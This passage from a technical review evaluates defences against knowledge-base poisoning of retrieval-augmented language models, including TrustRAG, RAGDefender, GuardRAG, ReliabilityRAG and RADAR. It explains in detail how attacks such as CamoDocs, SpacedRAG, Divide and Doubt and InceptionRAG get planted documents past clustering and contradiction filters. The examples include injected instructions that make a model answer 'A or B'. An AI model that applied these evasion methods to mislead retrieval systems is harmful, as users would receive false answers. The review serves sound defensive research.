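| TrustRAG | 91.48% | 5.79% | 12.78% | 43.70% |
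| No retrieval | 100% | 3.28% | 100% | 37.20% |

On NeoQA, retrieval raised accuracy by 25.9 points, and TrustRAG erased 23.3 of them, or 90% of the gain. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, which was 45% of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added.

The deletions are enough to explain the loss on NeoQA. If accuracy fell in proportion to the share of documents removed, deleting 91.48% of them would leave it at about 5.5%, close to the measured 5.79%. The same calculation for HotpotQA gives 47.6%, almost four points above the measured figure. The extra loss may arise because HotpotQA questions need several facts, so losing one document can make the others useless. The self-check may also have led the model to reject good evidence in favour of a mistaken memory. Jung and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations.

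The HotpotQA result also conflicts with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found a gain of three points with the same model. Their timing test used 100 questions per dataset. If their accuracy tests did too, the gain is only three questions and could easily be chance. Jung and colleagues' larger sample gives better evidence of a loss.

### Why familiar benchmarks hide the cost

The harm a filter does depends on how many clean documents it removes and how much the model needed them. Both tend to be low on familiar benchmarks.

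Models are trained on much of Wikipedia, which contains many of the answers to older benchmark questions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on NQ, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of questions correctly without documents and 71% with them. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 70% without documents and 69% with them, and GPT-4o scored 76% either way. A filter could therefore delete every document with little effect on accuracy on these questions. TrustRAG's self-check also has an advantage here, because the answers the model learned in training are usually correct.

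The collections also make the filter less likely to delete clean documents. The search for a typical NQ question returns a few relevant documents and a loose mix of others. NeoQA's collection, however, contains 1,440 articles from 12 invented storylines, so the five best matches will often be reports of the same events. TrustRAG probably removed so many of them because a clustering filter can have trouble distinguishing several reports of one event from several planted versions of one false claim.

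An operator's collection may resemble NeoQA in both respects. A company's files can include many versions of the same policy or many reports on the same incident, and a public model will not have seen them in training. The filter would then be most likely to delete documents in the cases where the model depends on them.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether changing the tightness threshold would solve the problem on NeoQA. They tried ten values besides TrustRAG's default, which they give as 0.88, slightly above the 0.85 in the TrustRAG paper. With a higher threshold, the filter should delete fewer documents, because a group has to be tighter to look suspicious.

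| Tightness threshold | Documents removed, no attack | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.70 | 97.93% | 4.32% to 4.93% |
| 0.80 | 97.10% | 4.75% |
| 0.88 (default) | 91.48% | 5.79% |
| 0.90 | 86.81% | 7.69% |
| 0.99 | 63.87% | 12.62% |

Even at 0.99, TrustRAG removed almost two thirds of the documents and its accuracy stayed below half that of ordinary RAG. The discrepancy over the default therefore makes little difference. Jung and colleagues conclude that no setting can make the filter usable on NeoQA.

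That conclusion goes slightly beyond the test, which varied only one of the two thresholds. A threshold of 0.99 should remove only nearly identical documents. Either many NeoQA articles are that similar, or the software also deletes documents for another reason, such as word overlap alone. In the second case, raising the ROUGE-L threshold might save more articles. Jung and colleagues did not test SeCon-RAG, whose second filter might also spare some of these articles.

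A result in the latest version of TrustRAG, which predates this test, suggests that the filter can help even when a model depends on retrieval. Zhou and colleagues tried it on RAMDocs, a benchmark that pairs questions with conflicting and irrelevant documents, including some about different people or things with the same name. Accuracy was 5.8% without retrieval, 32.6% with ordinary RAG, and 39.6% with TrustRAG using Llama-3.3-70B. Unlike the clean NeoQA test, RAMDocs contains misleading material that is worth removing. Its documents are probably also more varied, which would make the clustering filter less likely to delete the good ones.

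When Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question in NeoQA, designed to have widely spread embeddings, the share of documents that TrustRAG removed fell from 91% to 55%, and accuracy rose from 5.8% to 9.1%. The planted documents probably broke up the tight groups that the genuine articles had formed.

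## How do attackers get past clustering filters?

Clustering filters rely on planted documents being more alike than clean ones, which is usually true of existing attacks. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 poisoned questions from three attacks and three datasets. In 896 cases the planted documents were closer to one another than to the clean documents, and in 862 a clustering algorithm put all of them in one group. But the planted documents may be alike only because of how these attacks generate them. PoisonedRAG, for instance, starts every document with the same question and uses one model to write all the false passages. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to write more varied documents.

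### How similar must planted documents be?

Each planted document must be close to the question to reach the top k, and documents close to the same point cannot be very far from one another. A short calculation gives the minimum similarity between them.

Suppose an attacker plants n documents, each with cosine similarity s to the question. Let c be the average cosine similarity between pairs of these documents. Scale every embedding to length 1, which leaves cosine similarities unchanged, and let μ be the average of the n document embeddings. Each document embedding now has dot product s with the question's embedding, so μ does too. Because the question's embedding has length 1, this dot product cannot exceed the length of μ, so ‖μ‖ ≥ s.

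The length of μ also depends on c. Multiplying out μ·μ gives n products of an embedding with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) products of two different embeddings, which average c. Therefore

‖μ‖² = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n ≥ s²

and rearranging gives

c ≥ s² − (1 − s²)/(n − 1)

The average similarity reaches this minimum when the documents are spaced evenly around the question, like the ribs of an open umbrella around its shaft. With five documents and s = 0.8, the minimum is 0.64 − 0.36/4 = 0.55, far below TrustRAG's threshold of 0.85. Planting more documents raises the minimum only slightly, to 0.60 for ten, and never above s², or 0.64. Five documents are guaranteed an average similarity of at least 0.85 only if each has a similarity of about 0.94 or more to the question. Planted documents can therefore be retrieved without forming a tight cluster, unless only near-copies of the question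 can reach the top five.

Jung and colleagues prove in their CamoDocs paper that the planted documents' mean squared distance from their own average cannot exceed their mean squared distance from the question. The closer attackers move their documents to the question, the less they can spread them out.

The calculation assumes that an attacker can place embeddings anywhere, but real text cannot reach every point. Passages that argue for the same false answer also share a subject and a claim, which makes their embeddings more similar. Genuine documents show that text can match a question without forming a tight group, although they do not all have to support one false answer. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average similarity on MS-MARCO of 0.309 between clean documents and 0.976 between planted ones.

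The filter may also use a different embedding model from the retriever. TrustRAG clusters with SimCSE, while most of these experiments retrieve with a model called Contriever. The minimum then applies only to similarity as measured by Contriever, not SimCSE. The attacker can also be less sure of evading the filter, since documents that are far apart under one model may be close together under another.

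### Spreading the documents out

PoisonedRAG's documents must rank highly in retrieval and make the model give the attacker's answer. Vogelbacher's December 2025 thesis, *SpacedRAG*, adds a spacing condition, which requires the documents to be dissimilar from one another. Vogelbacher treats all three conditions as a single optimisation problem and tests attackers with different levels of knowledge about the RAG system. In collections of millions of texts, up to 84% of the planted documents got past TrustRAG, and the attack success rate (ASR) reached 70%.

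CamoDocs, from August 2026, spreads documents out in a different way. Each document joins a passage of harmless, relevant text to a passage that supports the false answer, and none of them copies the question. The attacker then replaces some words in the harmless passages to increase

(1/n) Σⱼ ‖eⱼ − μ‖

where eⱼ is the embedding of document j's harmless passage and μ is now the average of those embeddings. This is nearly the reverse of K-means, which looks for groups whose members lie close to their average. The false passages stay unchanged so that they remain persuasive. The attacker cannot see the victim's retriever or answering model and measures the spread with a publicly available embedding model instead.

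Jung and colleagues considered the usual 100 test questions too few, so they used 1,000 from each of three benchmarks. They planted ten documents per question and fetched five. To see which parts of the attack mattered, they added them one at a time and measured the ASR against TrustRAG, on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| False passages only | 8.7% |
| Adding harmless passages | 10.4% |
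| Splitting both kinds of passage into smaller pieces | 11.5% |
| Choosing replacement words that spread the embeddings | 28.7% |
| Preferring replacements that read more naturally | 29.1% |

Spreading the embeddings accounts for 17.2 of the 20.4 points gained. Some of that comes from changing the text at all, since replacing words at random gave an ASR of 16.3%, and the rest depends on choosing the right words.

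Under TrustRAG's own embedding model, the documents with random replacements had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the full CamoDocs attack. The CamoDocs documents were still very alike, but their average was just below 0.88, the threshold at which TrustRAG treated a group as suspicious in this test.

A lower threshold would catch more of them. On NeoQA, lowering it to 0.70 cut the ASR from 23% to 9%, but at that setting TrustRAG deletes nearly all the documents even when there is no attack.

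Two further tests show the limits of spreading. When Jung and colleagues put the question back at the start of each document, the ASR against TrustRAG fell from 29.1% to 10.4%, as expected if the shared text pulls the embeddings together. When they planted 25 documents instead of ten, the ASR fell from 29.1% to 19.0%. They suggest that the larger set forms a denser cluster. Another possible reason is that the retriever still passes on only five documents, and the best five matches out of 25 are likely to be more alike than the best five out of ten. The 25 documents were also shorter, because the attacker cut the same passages into smaller pieces.

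The spread carried over to other retrievers but was less effective. The attack success rate against TrustRAG was 25.0% with a recent open retriever, Qwen3-emb-0.6B, and 20.9% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

### Planting only one document

CamoDocs also works on commercial models. Averaged over seven defences on HotpotQA, its ASR was 61.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, higher than any of the older attacks in the comparison. But most of those defences do not look for clusters. Against TrustRAG alone, the rates were 23.9% and 8.3%, and an older attack often did as well as CamoDocs or better. These are the success rates against TrustRAG on HotpotQA:

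| Answering model | PoisonedRAG, ten documents | CorruptRAG, one document | CamoDocs, ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.4% | 28.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.6% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 8.3% |

CorruptRAG plants a single document, which has no near-copies to cluster with, although Zhang and colleagues did not design it to evade clustering. CamoDocs gets the same benefit by spreading ten documents apart. When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG documents per question, its attack success rate with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.0% to 8.3%.

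CorruptRAG also did better than CamoDocs on NQ and MS-MARCO with all three open models, by 0.8 to 15.9 points. On NQ, CamoDocs succeeded on only 9% to 11% of questions, little more than PoisonedRAG's 6% to 7%. Poorer retrieval probably explains part of this, since false passages on NQ often fail to reach the top five unless they include a copy of the question.

If an attacker faces only a clustering filter, planting one document usually works at least as well as disguising ten. It also takes less computing time. Jung and colleagues needed about 32 minutes on one graphics processor to prepare the ten documents for a single question. The advantage of CamoDocs is that it avoids filters that look for a copy of the question.

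### Varying the wording

TrustRAG's word-overlap test is meant to protect clean documents, but it also gives attackers another way past the filter, because a tight group of planted documents can survive if they share little wording.

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) exploit this with five documents in different styles, each giving different support for the false answer. They limit how much wording any two documents share, as measured by ROUGE-L, which TrustRAG also uses. One of the five also casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The attack is adaptive because it targets the properties that the filter measures, even though the attacker never sees the filter's decisions.

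On 100 HotpotQA questions, averaged over three models, PoisonedRAG succeeded against TrustRAG 2.3% of the time, while the new attack succeeded 29.0% of the time, or 36.3% when the attacker could also read the retriever's parameters. Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the reply contained the false answer and omitted the correct one, so a looser criterion could only raise these rates. Si and colleagues' SeCon-RAG, which requires a second reason to delete a document, gave about the same protection against the new attack, with corresponding rates of 26.3% and 38.0%.

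In a separate test, Chen and colleagues removed the limits on shared wording. The share of planted documents that got past the clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%, and the average attack success rate against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 43.6% to 26.5%. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 93% to 95% of the time with or without the limits, so varying the wording barely weakened it, unlike leaving out the question.

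### Why the reported success rates differ

SpacedRAG's attack success rate of 70% is more than twice that of CamoDocs against the same defence. The filter does not explain much of this gap, because most CamoDocs documents also got through. In the HotpotQA test with Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of the fetched documents were planted, and TrustRAG removed 25.5% of everything fetched. Even if everything it removed was planted, about 73% of the planted documents would have survived.

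| Attack | Planted documents that passed the filter | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SpacedRAG, best result | 84% | 70% |
| CamoDocs, HotpotQA | at least 73% | 29% |
| Divide and Doubt, average over TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG | 90% | 44% |

The last two attacks lost most of their effectiveness after the filter, when the answering model compared the surviving documents with its own knowledge. In another CamoDocs test, Jung and colleagues replaced K-means in TrustRAG with DBSCAN, which forms a cluster only where points are densely packed. DBSCAN treated between 95% and 100% of the fetched documents as isolated points, so the filter deleted nothing. The ASR was only 37% to 39%, compared with 76% when the only defence was a perplexity filter that barely affected the attack. The model's self-check therefore seems to have cut the ASR roughly in half, while clustering with K-means lowered it by only another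 eight to ten points.

Vogelbacher describes SpacedRAG as a way around clustering and ROUGE-L tests, both part of TrustRAG's first stage. If the self-check was not running in those experiments, an ASR of 70% is about what one would expect from the CamoDocs results. If it was running, SpacedRAG's documents must have been much better than CamoDocs's at persuading the model. The attackers' knowledge may also have differed. Vogelbacher's figure is the highest across several levels of attacker knowledge, whereas the CamoDocs attacker had to use a substitute embedding model.

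An operator who runs only the clustering stage should probably expect success rates closer to SpacedRAG's.

### A filter without a fixed threshold

The strongest evidence that clustering can withstand an adaptive attacker comes from RAGDefender, a filter Kim and colleagues introduce in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*. It estimates how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned and deletes that many, starting with those most similar to the others, rather than comparing similarity with a fixed threshold.

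For a question that one document can answer, the filter starts the estimate by dividing the documents into two groups by similarity. It then picks five important terms using TF-IDF, a score that favours words frequent in one document but uncommon across the set. If more than half of the documents contain at least three of these terms, the filter treats the larger group as poisoned and uses its size as the estimate. Otherwise it uses the size of the smaller group. For questions that need several documents, the filter counts the documents that are unusually similar to the rest.

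If RAGDefender estimates that N documents are poisoned, it finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of documents. It scores each document by adding up the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to, then deletes the N documents with the highest scores. In an example from Kim and colleagues' slides, three false documents have similarities of about 0.3 to one another and at most 0.14 to the one true document. TrustRAG would miss them because its similarity threshold is 0.85, but RAGDefender deletes all three because they are the most similar documents in the set. To evade RAGDefender, planted documents have to be about as varied as the clean ones, rather than just fall below a fixed threshold as they do in CamoDocs.

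Kim and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on MS-MARCO, with twice as many planted documents as clean ones. The ASR without a defence was 97%. With RAGDefender, it was:

| Change to the planted documents | ASR |
|---|---|
| Lower cosine similarity to one another | 15% |
| Synonyms | 12% |
| Paraphrases with different sentence structures | 8% |
| All of these combined | 13% |

At the same ratio, unmodified PoisonedRAG documents had an ASR of 4% to 10%, depending on the answering model, so adapting the documents helped the attacker only a little. In another test, on NQ, the attacker planted several groups of documents, each supporting a different false answer. RAGDefender cut the ASR from 99% to 18%, even with ten times as many planted documents as clean ones.

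Most of these tests were fairly easy for the filter. Synonyms and paraphrases change a document's words but keep its meaning, so they may disrupt the TF-IDF count without changing its embedding much. Groups of documents that support different false answers still form tight clusters, and they also compete to influence the model's answer.

Lowering the similarity between planted documents is a more serious test, because it targets the property the filter relies on. But Kim and colleagues report only the resulting ASR, not how far the similarity fell or how many documents passed the filter. The filter may have worked well on varied documents, or the documents may have remained too similar to test it. With CamoDocs, how the words were changed made a large difference, so one failed attempt does not show that a better one would fail. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future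 work.

### When every fetched document is poisoned

RAGDefender did much worse in the tests by Chen and colleagues, even without an adaptive attack. With five documents planted and five retrieved, ordinary PoisonedRAG succeeded on 87–96% of HotpotQA questions, about as often as with no defence. The filter did work against prompt injection, cutting that attack's success rate from 41–59% to at most 3%.

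The difference probably comes from Kim and colleagues' assumption that the retriever fetches at least one clean document. RAGDefender can never delete the whole set. When it divides the documents into two groups, it uses the size of one group as its estimate of how many are poisoned, so it keeps as many documents as the other group contains. When it counts unusually similar documents instead, the count can't include every document, because they can't all be above average. If all five documents are poisoned, at least one therefore reaches the model, with no clean document to contradict it.

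This situation was unlikely to arise in Kim and colleagues' experiments. In an NQ test with 20 planted documents and five clean ones, the filter estimated an average of 21.4 poisoned documents, so it must have examined more than the usual five. The clean documents were available to it, even though they were outnumbered. In a system that fetches only five documents, an attacker could defeat the filter by filling all five places with planted documents.

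TrustRAG can delete every document and let the model answer from memory, which helps explain why PoisonedRAG succeeded against it only about 2% of the time in the same tests.

### Letting the attacker use the filter's feedback

GuardRAG, from October 2026, fetches ten documents instead of five to reduce the risk that every retrieved document is poisoned. It removes near-duplicates and groups the rest using a similarity threshold set separately for each question. It then deletes the most suspicious group of three or more documents, treating groups as more suspicious if they are large, tight and close to the question. The answering model does not check the documents against its own knowledge, so the results measure the effect of clustering more directly.

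Jiao and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks with five planted documents per question. In the first, the attacker wrote three documents of one kind and two of another to split the cluster. GuardRAG still removed 99% of the planted documents and cut the ASR from 76% to 6%. But the attack did not split the cluster as intended. GuardRAG deletes only one group per question, so it could not have removed 99% of the planted documents unless nearly all of those for each question had stayed in a single group.

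The second attack was harder to stop. The attacker wrote 15 candidate documents per question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose which five to plant. The filter removed only 72% of the planted documents, and the ASR rose to 23%, compared with 77% without a defence. Spreading the documents out made them only slightly less likely to be retrieved. At least three reached the top ten for 93% of questions, compared with 100% in the first attack. An attacker who kept rewriting the documents in response to the filter, instead of choosing among 15 finished ones, might do better.

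GuardRAG is also unlikely to stop an attacker who plants only one or two documents, because it ignores groups smaller than three. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few planted documents may leave too weak a pattern to detect. Deleting smaller groups would risk removing more clean documents, and GuardRAG already removes some when they agree closely. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to an unpoisoned collection, the filter removed 36% of the clean documents and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

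## How does a contradiction graph select documents, and can the check be fooled?

A contradiction graph compares the answers that documents lead to. It can expose even a single planted document, because that document's answer conflicts with the one that the genuine documents support. A clustering filter has little evidence to use in this case, since it looks for documents that resemble one another.

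Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, built a filter of this kind for AI-assisted web search, where the retriever is a search engine. They reason that attackers will struggle to reach the top positions because search companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades, so the filter trusts high-ranked documents more than low-ranked ones.

### Building the graph

The answering model first answers the question once for each fetched document, using only that document. If a document does not contain the answer, the model replies "I don't know" and the filter drops that document.

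A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares the remaining answers in pairs and estimates how likely each pair is to agree, conflict or be unrelated. If the probability of a conflict is at least 0.5, the filter treats the two documents as contradictory.

The contradiction graph has one node per document and a line between any two whose answers conflict. The filter looks for the maximum independent set, the largest group of nodes with no lines between them. If two groups are equally large, it compares their lists of search ranks and keeps the group with the higher-ranked document at the first difference. The model then reads the full text of the documents in that group and writes the final answer.

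Suppose the search returns five documents for the *Mission: Impossible* question. The first three each lead the model to answer "Lalo Schifrin", and the last two, which an attacker planted, each lead it to answer "John Williams". Each correct answer conflicts with each false one, so the graph has six lines. The three correct documents form the largest group with no lines between its members, so the filter deletes both planted ones.

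If the third document had not contained the answer, the filter would have dropped it, leaving two correct documents and two planted ones. To break the tie, the filter would have kept the correct pair because that pair included the top search result. If a planted document had ranked first, the filter would have kept the planted pair by the same rule.

Now suppose the attacker changes the planted documents so that each leads the model to answer "Lalo Schifrin or John Williams". This answer does not contradict "Lalo Schifrin", so all six lines disappear. The largest group then contains all five documents, and the filter deletes nothing.

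### Sampling from a longer list

An exact search must check every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra document. Twenty documents give about a million groups, which a computer can check in milliseconds, but fifty give far too many to check. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw small random samples and build the graph from those.

In the paper's tests with 50 documents, the filter drew 20 samples of two documents each. Each document was 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. The model answered the question from each sample, and the filter applied the same contradiction check to the 20 answers, with each sample as a node. The model then used the documents in the selected samples to produce the final answer.

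A planted document at the bottom of the list will usually have no effect, whatever its content, because it is unlikely to be sampled. If the filter has not dropped any documents as irrelevant, these weights give the top document about a 99% chance of appearing in at least one sample, compared with about 28% for the document at rank 25 and about 2% for the one at rank 50.

A planted document at the top will appear in about four of the 20 samples, often paired with a genuine one. If the model gives the correct answer for just one of those pairs, the planted document can pass the filter along with the genuine one.

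### Results against static attacks

Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a false answer and a supporting passage for each question. They then replaced the document at a chosen rank with that passage, so the attack never had to get past the search engine. These are the shares of questions answered correctly with ten fetched documents, using 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about the news, and 500 from NQ:

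| Model and benchmark | System | No attack | False document at rank 1 | False document at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, NQ | Ordinary RAG | 56% | 56% | 42% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
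| GPT-4o-mini, NQ | Ordinary RAG | 67% | 59% | 64% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 64% | 66% |

The filter restored most of the accuracy lost to the attack and lowered accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The evidence is strongest on RealtimeQA, where a single false document sharply reduced the undefended system's accuracy. On NQ with GPT-4o-mini, the attack lowered accuracy by only three to eight points, so there was little for any filter to recover.

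The filter also worked well for long answers. When Llama3.2-3B wrote short biographies with the filter and no attack, GPT-4o scored them 73 out of 100 on average, about the same as with ordinary RAG. RobustRAG, which builds its answer from keywords that several documents share, scored 56.

With Mistral-7B and ten documents, the extra model calls raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Most of the increase came from answering the question separately for each document, while the contradiction checks took 0.03 seconds.

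### When correct documents are outnumbered

ReliabilityRAG works only if the correct documents form the largest consistent group. This condition can fail even when the attacker controls well under half of the list, because many search results do not contain the answer. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in only 26% of the documents retrieved for RealtimeQA questions, 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA. A list of ten may therefore hold only two or three documents that support the correct answer, so three planted documents could match or outnumber them.

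Jiao and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG while evaluating their own filter, GuardRAG. They used PoisonedRAG's documents and a list of ten, with either three or five of the documents planted. The ASR was:

| Model and benchmark | Three planted, no defence | Three planted, ReliabilityRAG | Five planted, no defence | Five planted, ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 32% | 16% | 30% | 46% |
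| GPT-4o, NQ | 22% | 14% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 22% | 20% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 74% | 18% | 77% | 48% |
| Llama-2-13B, NQ | 68% | 14% | 80% | 30% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS-MARCO | 72% | 12% | 87% | 42% |

With five planted documents and GPT-4o, the filter made the attack more successful on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. A likely reason is that GPT-4o can often pick out the correct answer when given documents on both sides, but the filter had deleted the correct documents because they were the smaller group. Llama-2-13B was misled by the planted documents much more often, so the filter still helped.

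This attack was static. Any attacker who can plant enough documents can exploit the same weakness, which Mohanty and colleagues call the minority-poison assumption.

The filter also has no good way to handle questions with several defensible answers. Genuine documents may then contradict one another, and the filter keeps the largest group or, in a tie, the one with the highest-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such cases and either present several views or ask the user to clarify the question.

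### An answer that avoids contradiction

An attacker with a single document cannot outnumber the correct documents, but can try to write one that does not conflict with them. Knowing the 0.5 threshold does not help much, because the NLI model usually gives conflict probabilities close to 0 or 1. When Shen and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, their results barely changed. The attacker therefore needs an answer that gets a conflict probability near 0.

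Shen and colleagues tested the ambiguous answer from the example above. If the correct answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted document contains an instruction for the language model to answer "A or B", which the NLI model rarely labels as contradicting A. They planted one document per RealtimeQA question, using Mistral-7B and the sampling version of the filter with 50 documents. They ran each test five times and compared the results with an ordinary prompt injection for B alone. An answer of "A or B" counted as wrong.

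| Rank of planted document | Attack | Planted document selected | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Static, "B" | 61.4% | 55.2% | 38.8% |
| 1 | Adaptive, "A or B" | 72.4% | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| 25 | Static, "B" | 12.3% | 69.0% | 21.2% |
| 25 | Adaptive, "A or B" | 12.6% | 70.6% | 28.6% |
| 50 | Static, "B" | 0.8% | 71.8% | 9.2% |
| 50 | Adaptive, "A or B" | 0.8% | 71.2% | 33.4% |

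When the planted document was ranked first, giving an ambiguous answer got it past the filter more often, but accuracy did not fall. Shen and colleagues explain that when the model reads this document alongside others that support A, it often answers A. The attacker had to include the correct answer to pass the check, which made the document less persuasive.

The results without a filter partly support this explanation. At rank 50, accuracy was 9.2% under the static attack and 33.4% under the adaptive one, so the ambiguous answer did far less harm. But at rank 1, the two attacks were equally harmful without the filter, and rank 1 was also the only position where the ambiguous answer clearly improved the document's chance of selection. Perhaps the ambiguous answer is weak only when the documents around it mostly agree on A. The filter creates that situation by deleting conflicting and irrelevant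 documents, whereas an unfiltered list contains many documents that support no answer.

The two lower positions barely test the contradiction check, because sampling alone should exclude the planted document from about 72% of questions at rank 25 and 98% at rank 50. Better wording could hardly change the result. The ten-document version would be a harder test because it puts every relevant document into the graph. An ambiguous document would then probably pass at any rank, but Shen and colleagues did not report this test.

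The experiment shows that an attacker can fool the check, but that one way of doing so gains little. It doesn't rule out more effective ways. Shen and colleagues chose the wording by hand and did not search for other answers that would avoid a contradiction while making the model more likely to choose B. They also planted a command instead of a false passage, and they acknowledge that attackers who know more about the filter might find better strategies.

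### Random errors and deliberate ones

An attacker might also word a document so that the NLI model misses an obvious conflict. The model Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test but 70% accurate on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool such models.

To see how much such mistakes matter, Shen and colleagues reversed a random share of the model's decisions, turning conflicts into non-conflicts and vice versa. They used prompt injection on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B and ten documents:

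| Share of decisions reversed | Accuracy, attack at rank 1 | Accuracy, attack at rank 5 | Accuracy, attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| 30% | 64% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 55% | 54% | 51% |

Reversing half of the decisions at random makes every line in the graph random, so the graph no longer carries any information about which answers conflict. Accuracy with the attack at rank 10 was still 51%, compared with 12% for ordinary RAG, so much of the protection in this test must come from something other than detecting contradictions. One source may be the removal of irrelevant documents, which would otherwise dilute the correct ones. Random lines also make the filter delete some documents by chance, sometimes including the planted one.

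Random errors are also much less dangerous than deliberate ones, because they affect genuine and planted documents alike and sometimes help the defender. An attacker would cause errors only in comparisons that involve the planted document. In a graph with six correct documents and one planted one, six missed conflicts out of 21 comparisons would let the planted one through every time. That is an error rate of 29%, about the same as in the second row of the table, where accuracy stayed above 60%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks directly on the NLI model need more study.

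### Claims split between documents

The contradiction check uses the answer that each document produces alone, but the model writes its final answer after reading several documents together. Shen and colleagues recognise that a document could seem harmless alone but mislead the model when read with others. They consider this attack less practical because a document must diverge from the genuine ones to cause a false answer, which they argue would expose it to the check. They don't account for the possibility that the divergence appears only in the final answer, after the check is over.

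Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, developed an attack of this kind that splits the false claim between two documents. One links the attacker's answer to a similar subject, and the other claims that this subject and the one in the question have the same answer. Neither document directly connects the question to the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer it. The attacker also adds wording that makes the documents seem authoritative, choosing it based on the system's responses.

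With two planted documents among ten, Gemini 2.0 Flash answering and no defence, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of NQ questions and 90.3% of HotpotQA questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran it against ReliabilityRAG's independent-set filter. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, they report that more than 85% of successful attacks still worked with the filter on (the bypass rate). An attacker who exploits the difference between reading documents separately and reading them together can therefore defeat the filter by planting only a fifth of the documents.

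ReliabilityRAG drops documents that lead the model to answer "I don't know". This rule should help here, because neither planted document answers the question by itself. Either the tested filter lacked the rule, which Shen and colleagues describe as only a convenience, or the model answered anyway. The second explanation is plausible because the attacker starts each document with the question to help it rank highly.

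A stricter rule might stop the attack but would also remove useful evidence. In a multi-step benchmark such as HotpotQA, two genuine documents may each contain half the information needed, so the model cannot answer from either one alone. Shen and colleagues did not test on a multi-step benchmark.

### Replacing the independent set with a minimum cut

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate answers and the NLI model but chooses the documents differently. The independent-set method treats each pair of answers as either conflicting or not, while RADAR uses the NLI model's scores directly, so a slight conflict counts for less than a clear one.

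It chooses which documents to keep by minimising a total cost:

Σ (kept) Fᵢ + Σ (dropped) Sᵢ + Σ (i kept, j dropped) Mᵢⱼ

Fᵢ measures how strongly document i's answer conflicts with the others, giving more weight to answers with wide support. Sᵢ is higher when document i's answer has wide support and the document ranks highly. Mᵢⱼ measures how closely the answers of documents i and j agree. The total therefore rises when RADAR keeps a document that conflicts with the consensus, drops a well-supported one, or keeps only one of two documents whose answers agree.

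Finding the lowest total is equivalent to a minimum-cut problem, where the goal is to split a network in two by cutting the connections with the smallest combined weight. Computers can solve this problem exactly without trying every possible group of documents.

In the example with three documents for Schifrin and two for Williams, suppose that matching answers have an agreement score of 1, different answers have a conflict score of 1, and all other scores are 0. RADAR measures an answer's support by its centrality, which is high when the answer agrees with others that have high centrality. The three Schifrin documents receive all of the centrality, so Sᵢ is 0 and Fᵢ is 1 for the two planted Williams documents, while Fᵢ is 0 for the correct ones. Keeping the correct documents and dropping the planted ones gives the objective its lowest possible value, zero. If three documents were planted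 and two were correct, RADAR would keep the planted ones instead.

If the planted documents produce the answer "Lalo Schifrin or John Williams" and the NLI model detects no conflict, Fᵢ is 0 for every document. Keeping all five then has a total cost of zero, so the minimum cut removes nothing. RADAR later drops any kept answer whose average cosine similarity to the others is below 0.3, but an ambiguous answer that contains the correct one would probably pass, so replacing the independent set with a minimum cut does not remove the weakness.

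Chen and colleagues tested RADAR with the same ambiguous answer, using RealtimeQA and a DeepSeek model:

| Documents fetched | Rank of planted document | Accuracy, static attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 69% | 69% | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 75% | 74% | 5% | 6% |
| 50 | 1 | 72% | 72% | 5% | 8% |
| 50 | 25 | 76% | 75% | 3% | 5% |
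| 50 | 50 | 76% | 74% | 3% | 5% |

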